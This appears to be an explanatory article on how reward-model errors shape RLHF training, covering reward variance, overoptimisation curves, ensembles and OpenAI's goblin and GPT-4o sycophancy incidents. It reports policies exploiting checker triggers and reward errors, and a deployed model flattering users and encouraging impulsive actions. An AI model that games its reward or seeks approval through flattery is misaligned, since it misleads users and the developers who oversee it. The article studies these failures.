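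All-or-nothing credit can also fail if the two requirements conflict, as correctness and brevity did in Li, Woo and colleagues' experiment.

### Random errors and errors the policy can trigger

Automatic answer checkers replace the reward model in much of the training on mathematics and code, and research on them provides separate evidence that a reward error's effect depends on its probability multiplied by its advantage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these checkers' mistakes. In one of them, Egashira and colleagues made a checker for arithmetic problems accept wrong answers that contained a certain trigger. The damage tracked the trigger's starting frequency multiplied by the advantage it brought. With the word "python" as the trigger, accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent for an error-free checker. With the opening "Certainly",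 accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

Errors unrelated to anything in the answer do much less harm. Suppose a checker randomly accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 30 per cent of correct ones. Correct answers then get an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.3. The gap is 0.4 instead of 1, so in theory the policy learns in the right direction at 40 per cent of the usual speed. In a coding experiment from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best average reward on unit tests was 0.869 with these error rates and 0.892 with rates of 5 per cent, though each figure comes from a single run.

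Gupta and Joshi also report exceptions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of the training questions, close to the 75.9 per cent it scored after training without reward errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30 per cent of the questions.

A learned reward model's errors are mostly tied to features of the answer, such as flattery, so the policy can learn to trigger them.

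### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

If the policy's answers all have nearly the same score, the advantages are close to zero and the logits barely move, however well the reward model ranks the answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the spread of the scores by the *reward variance*, the average squared difference between the scores of the policy's answers to a prompt and their mean.

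If a policy gives three answers equally often, one reward model might score them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a variance of 0.107, and another might score them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, a variance of 0.00007. Both rank the answers in the same order, so a test of accuracy can't distinguish them. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so the minimum time is about 12 times as long with the second model.

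Their experiment used ArmoRM as the ground-truth reward. They trained reward models on ArmoRM's preferences between pairs of answers. The answers came from the policy itself (Pythia-2.8B) and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, in proportions that varied between reward models. They made a perfectly accurate but compressed reward by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale, since doubling every score would quadruple the variance.

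| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Model trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Model trained on UltraFeedback's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

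Training on the compressed reward raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. The advantage didn't last because the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner with a learned reward model and could start to fall.

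After one pass, the gain in ground-truth reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the compressed one, which was built to be accurate and slow. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship between accuracy and improvement can differ for other sets of reward models.

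GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, so scores of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 have the same effect as scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets this division as a step size that adapts to each prompt. The division also enlarges errors along with real differences. Suppose the true rewards of a group have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the reward errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.05. Only 4 per cent of the variance in the scores is then real, yet this prompt influences the policy as much as one where nearly all the variance is real. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the reward variance. In tests with a learned reward model, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved both the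 quality and the variety of a policy's answers.

Other researchers have used reward variance to choose prompts or to design reward models. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) favours prompts with high variance, which for right-or-wrong rewards means prompts that the policy solves about half the time. According to the paper, variance is only a proxy for update size, which also depends on how the policy's probabilities respond to its weights. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) trains a cost model to spread out its predictions. Its derivation shows that a larger spread raises the upper limit on the size of the policy's updates, which allows faster learning but doesn't guarantee it.

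In Shang and colleagues' example, training with the true rewards stalls when the policy settles on the mediocre answer and the variance collapses. The starting variance doesn't explain the stall, since it is higher with the true rewards (0.82) than with the beneficial error (0.19), yet training is faster with the error.

### What accuracy predicts about the policy

Ordinary accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair as a miss. Shang and colleagues' *harm-aware accuracy* forgives a wrong ranking if the rejected answer's score is below the average score of the policy's own answers to that prompt. Suppose that average is 0.5, and the reward model gives the preferred answer 0.1 and the rejected one 0.3. The ranking is wrong, but the rejected answer shouldn't gain probability, so the measure doesn't count it as a miss. If the rejected answer had scored 0.8, it would. (The measure also forgives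 a low score for an answer that really is the best available, which the theory doesn't treat as benign.)

To test it, they trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, using 13 different reward models for each, and checked whether more accurate reward models produced more improvement. ArmoRM was again the "ground truth", used both to label the preferred answers and to measure the improvement. All the results are therefore about agreement with another reward model rather than with people.

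Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 for every language model. The paper's published figures imply that the rank correlation rose from about −0.1 with ordinary accuracy to just under 0.4 with harm-aware accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and from 0.14 to 0.29 for the 3-billion-parameter version. For OLMo-2-1B-SFT it was about −0.2 with either measure. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base it was 0.34 with both, because nearly every miss still counted as an error under harm-aware accuracy. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so none of these figures is strong evidence that either measure predicts improvement.

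A developer could also pick the reward model with the highest accuracy. For the two Llama models, choosing by ordinary accuracy lost 26 and 18 per cent of the best available improvement, while choosing by harm-aware accuracy lost none of it. For OLMo, choosing by harm-aware accuracy lost more than choosing by ordinary accuracy, 22 per cent compared with 16. Giving more weight to pairs of answers that the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help.

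One of the 13, a small reward model, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, shows how much depends on the policy. Its ordinary accuracy was 82.8 per cent, the sixth highest.

| Policy | Harm-aware accuracy | Change in ground-truth reward | Place among the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 89.2% | +0.22 | Last |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 85.0% | −1.95 | Last |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 85.4% | +0.28 | First |
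| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 83.2% | −0.97 | Last |

The 12 reward models other than InternLM2 all improved the smaller Llama model, by between 0.35 and 0.46. After training on InternLM2's scores, the same Llama model won only 0.9 per cent of comparisons with its untrained version when a GPT-4 model judged the answers, so the collapse wasn't an artefact of ArmoRM's scoring. Harm-aware accuracy didn't predict the collapse, since it was almost the same for this policy as for OLMo. Low ordinary accuracy didn't reliably predict failure either, since RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest of the 13, at 77.8 per cent, but produced the second-largest improvement in both OLMo and the larger Llama model.

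Accuracy was an even worse guide when Shang and colleagues measured it on a public test, RewardBench 2, instead of the training prompts. It correlated negatively with improvement. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, had already found a weak connection. Low scores roughly indicated poor results with PPO, but all the reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

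*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and offers a benchmark that tracks policy quality more closely.

Some reward models write out reasons before choosing an answer, and checking those reasons may help predict how good the trained policy will be. *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of 0.37 between reward models' accuracy on one dataset and the quality of the policies trained on them, compared with 0.95 for a score that also takes the reasons into account. However, the accuracies all lay between 73 and 76 per cent, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation hard to find. The comparison also included the paper's own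 reward models, which had been trained to give better reasons.

A reward model's accuracy can also change during training, because the policy starts to give different answers. In a small simulation from *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model that was accurate on the first policy's answers quickly became less accurate as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. This doesn't always happen. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a reward with the answer key on all 25,600 answers from a training run, and the average reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout. Even so, the reward's advantage over a weaker one only partly carried over to the policy, because for some groups of answers neither reward gave a usable signal.

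An accuracy figure therefore measures how often a reward model ranks pairs correctly, for answers like those in the test. Only the order of the scores matters in best-of-N sampling, in which a program generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. Policy-gradient training also depends on the gaps between scores and on which answers the policy already tends to give, neither of which accuracy measures. To predict how a reward model will change a particular policy, developers need at least to score a sample of that policy's own answers, and InternLM2's results suggest that even this may not reveal a coming collapse.

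## How optimisation selects for reward errors

A reward model's errors can average zero across all the answers a policy might write and still be large for the highest-scoring ones. An answer scores well because it is good, because the reward model overrates it, or both. Any procedure that favours high scores therefore also favours overrated answers.

### The best of a hundred answers

Suppose an answer's score is its ground-truth reward plus a reward error, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. A program samples 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the winning score averages about 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55.

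The ground-truth reward and the error vary equally, so each contributes about 1.77 to the winning score, or half of it. The chosen answer is much better than average, but only half as good as its score suggests. Selecting with a perfect reward model would have given an answer with a ground-truth reward of 2.51.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal distributions. With both averages at zero, an answer with score s has an expected ground-truth reward of

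s · Var(reward) / [Var(reward) + Var(error)]

If the error's standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 1, its variance is 0.25 and the ground-truth reward accounts for 80 per cent of the score's variance. The winning score then averages 2.80, of which 2.24 is ground-truth reward and 0.56 is error.

The reward model in the first example ranks 75 per cent of random pairs correctly, however many answers the program samples. But the error in the chosen answer rises from 1.77 with 100 samples to 2.72 with 10,000.

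The ground-truth reward also rises to 2.72, so more selection always helps in this example, but the ground-truth reward rises only half as fast as the scores. Gao and colleagues call this "regressional Goodhart", a term from Manheim and Garrabrant's classification. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.) With real reward models, the ground-truth reward can also fall.

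### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured this decline at OpenAI in 2022, using GPT-3 models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of annotators. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

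The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gain in gold score fitted

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling
- d(α − β · log d) for PPO

where α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. To see the shape, take α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-N sampling. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples. At d = 5 the gain has gone, and beyond that the curve predicts a policy worse than the original. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

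Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but going through the same ones four times gave none. The researchers tried only two sizes of policy. The larger one gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

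Independent normal errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, because with such errors the score would keep rising forever. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed this rise and fall. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced it with openly available models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the overall shape.

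Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data quantity, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gain in gold score that best-of-N sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

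If the peak were exactly proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40 per cent. The theory behind the formula treats each answer's ground-truth reward as an independent normal draw. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those. The best of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 · log n). The KL divergence from the original policy sets a similar limit, and the lower of the two applies. Developers should therefore let the policy move further from the original as the data grow, but only by about 2.3 units of KL divergence for each tenfold increase.

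The fits clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish √(log M) from log M much less well, with R² values of 0.992 and 0.990 for the smallest proxy. With noisy labels, log M fitted that proxy slightly better. Aouad and colleagues also located each peak by looking at the gold scores, which no developer has, and they tested neither human preferences nor an actual training run. (Their substitute for training reweighted a fixed set of answers by the exponential of the score.)

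### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The best-of-100 example also depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme errors are very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is huge, usually only one of them is huge.

Suppose the ground-truth reward is still standard normal, but the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t³. In a sample of a million answers, the largest error is then around 100, and the answer with that error is almost certainly selected. Ground-truth reward hardly affects the selection, so the selected answer's ground-truth reward averages only about 0.04, compared with 3.44 if the errors were normal.

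Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the ground-truth reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the score an answer must reach eventually brings the average ground-truth reward back to its starting value. If the error's tail is instead light enough and the ground-truth reward has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

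A KL penalty doesn't help when errors have heavy tails. With the errors above, a policy could raise its average score by about 15, for a KL divergence of only 0.15, by giving answers with errors over 1,000 1 per cent of the time. It could get about the same rise for a KL divergence of 0.0003 by giving answers with errors over a million just once in 100,000 times. Nearly all its answers would be the same as before, so their ground-truth reward would be too. With standard normal errors, raising the average error by 15 would take a KL divergence of at least 112.

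For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the average error at a KL divergence of K can't exceed √(2K). The penalty therefore limits the damage when the errors have light tails. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the policy's gold score at any given KL divergence was no higher with the penalty than without it, so the penalty had only the same effect on that score as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

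Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a Llama model were roughly normally distributed, while those of random token strings gave one ambiguous result. The researchers also searched for strings that one of the reward models would score very highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by about 0.02. These tests measured scores rather than errors, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, but the results suggest that extreme errors weren't the main problem for these reward models.

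Kwa and colleagues think the gold score in Gao and colleagues' work most likely fell because error and ground-truth reward aren't independent. If they were, a better answer would always have a better chance of a high score, so favouring high scores could never leave the policy worse than it started, even if heavy-tailed error cancelled all the gains.

The dependence of errors on ground-truth reward can be hard to see. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the errors average zero at every level of ground-truth reward, but only answers with a ground-truth reward between −1 and 1 have any error. Nearly all the highest scores then go to these mediocre answers, because a large error is more likely than an extremely good answer. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average ground-truth reward as selection increases, but the correct limit is 1, because answers near 1 need a slightly smaller error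 to reach the same score. With either limit, no amount of selection finds the excellent answers.

### Errors that several reward models share

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a part c that all the models share and a part u of its own. When these parts are independent, the average score of J models has an error variance of

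Var(c) + Var(u) / J

Adding models shrinks only the second term. The next table shows this for the best-of-100 example, with each model's error variance held at 1. Disagreement is the average variance of the models' scores for the same answer.

| Reward models | Shared part of the error variance | Ground-truth reward of the chosen answer | Reward error of the chosen answer | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
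| 1 | – | 1.77 | 1.77 | – |
| 5 | None | 2.29 | 0.46 | 0.8 |
| 5 | Half | 1.98 | 1.19 | 0.4 |
| Very many | Half | 2.05 | 1.02 | 0.5 |
| 5 | All | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |

When half the error variance is shared, an ensemble of five reward models is equivalent to only 1.67 independent ones, and adding thousands more barely helps. Disagreement between the models is a poor warning sign because it is zero in the last row, where the ensemble does no better than a single model.

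No analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding some amount to any answer's ground-truth reward and subtracting the same amount from every model's error. All the scores stay the same, so they are compatible with either version. Detecting a shared error therefore requires an outside standard, such as human labels or an exact checker. If researchers use a single stronger judge as the standard, its random mistakes look exactly like an error shared by all the reward models. Using two standards whose mistakes are independent solves this problem, but two similar language models are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

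Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in a version of Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for how much the scores differed. In one version, they flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

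With the flipped labels, best-of-N sampling still overoptimised when it used the average score, but not when it used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, even with 12,500 samples. All three kinds of ensemble beat single reward models, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with flipped ones. Under PPO, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

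These results probably overstate the benefits of ensembles. Apart from the random flips, the labels were correct by definition, so the proxies couldn't all learn the same human bias from them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human comparisons for two of its three tasks and found more limited benefits. The researchers pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each. At the largest size, the 25 reward models for a chatbot task had an average held-out accuracy of 69.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of just 0.6 points.

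Despite their similar accuracy, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. The answers each model scored highest got much lower scores from models with another pretraining seed than from models with the same one. The disagreements grew as PPO moved the policy away from its starting point. So the random seed used in pretraining, which has nothing to do with human preferences, affected which answers a reward model overrated.

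Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles that shared one, and both beat single models. But some errors occurred in every member. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and chatbots overused formulaic answers. Different seeds can't remove a bias in the human labels, which all the members shared. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adds that all the members may also err in the same way on unfamiliar answers.

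Taking an ensemble's lowest score can also go wrong, because comparisons don't fix a reward model's average score for a prompt. One member's scores might all be lower than the others', and the lowest score would then always be that member's. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. Ensembles also take more computation, which Duan and colleagues give as a reason for building their sparse reward model instead.

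### Relabelling the policy's own answers

Human labels on the policy's current answers can provide an independent check on the reward model. In the best-of-100 example, the winner has a score of 3.55 and a ground-truth reward of 1.77, while an average answer has 0 for both. Suppose annotators compare the two. The reward model predicts a 0.97 probability that they will prefer the winner, but the actual probability is 0.85 if they choose by ground-truth reward according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

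An accuracy test would miss this problem, because the reward model picks the preferred answer 85 per cent of the time. But the problem would show in the preference residuals, which average −0.12 on such pairs. About a hundred labels would be enough to distinguish that average from zero.

Developers can then train a new reward model on the fresh labels and continue training the policy with it. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their PPO curve. If the policy covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is β · d · log k higher than with a single reward model. With β = 0.2, d = 10 and four stages, the gain is 2.8. They assume that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, and they didn't test the estimate.

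Fresh labels don't change the α term, so they don't remove the regressional part of the problem. Each new reward model has new random errors, and optimisation selects for those too. Fresh labels also don't help if annotators prefer something that is bad for them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want, because the gold model's judgement is correct by definition. Two problems in OpenAI's deployed models are examples of what fresh labels might catch outside such experiments.

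### The goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases weren't alarming at the time, but usage rose again with GPT-5.4.

ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the "goblin" mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses.

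OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a separate reward signal. Investigators compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, and in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. This is only a correlation, since those answers may also have been more playful in other ways. But the signal was supposed to reward playfulness, and creature words are an easy way to make an answer seem playful, so a reward error of this kind is a plausible cause.

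The habit also spread to answers where the Nerdy reward didn't apply. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a model's rewarded answers become examples for later training, and it found many creature words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5's training had started before anyone found the cause.

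The policy's behaviour exposed a bias in the reward towards particular words that a test of held-out accuracy would probably have missed. OpenAI doesn't report the Nerdy reward's accuracy or explain how it was built, but a rough calculation shows how little such a bias could affect accuracy. If one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, only about one test pair in 500 includes such an answer. Even if the reward ranked all those pairs wrongly, its accuracy would fall by just 0.2 percentage points. Yet if mentioning a goblin added 0.5 to the reward and τ, the strength of the KL penalty, were 0.1, the best policy would mention goblins in about 13 per cent of its answers.

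Labelling a fresh sample of the policy's answers would have covered many more goblins but might not have exposed the error. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so an annotator who saw one pair of answers might have preferred the one with the goblin. The habit was annoying because it kept recurring, which can be measured by counting words across thousands of answers but not by comparing two. Labels on Nerdy answers would also have missed the spread to other answers, where the creatures were more out of place.

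### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. When training combines rewards, gains on one can offset losses on another. The assessment was early, and OpenAI didn't report how much each change contributed. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

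Unlike the goblin reward, the thumbs-up signal may have been an accurate measure of what it recorded. A reward model that predicted the ratings perfectly would have had no preference residual but would still have rewarded flattery if users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up. The reward error was the difference between users' immediate approval and what was good for them. Held-out accuracy can't detect that difference when the held-out labels are also thumbs-up ratings. The error became obvious only after the policy had learned to seek approval in conversations about anger or self-doubt.

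OpenAI had something close to fresh labels. Before the release, it gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The results suggested that these users liked the new model. More ratings of the same kind would presumably have given the same result.

Labels from people with a different standard might have revealed the sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and OpenAI had no separate test for it. OpenAI launched the update because users responded positively. It later called that the wrong decision, began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.
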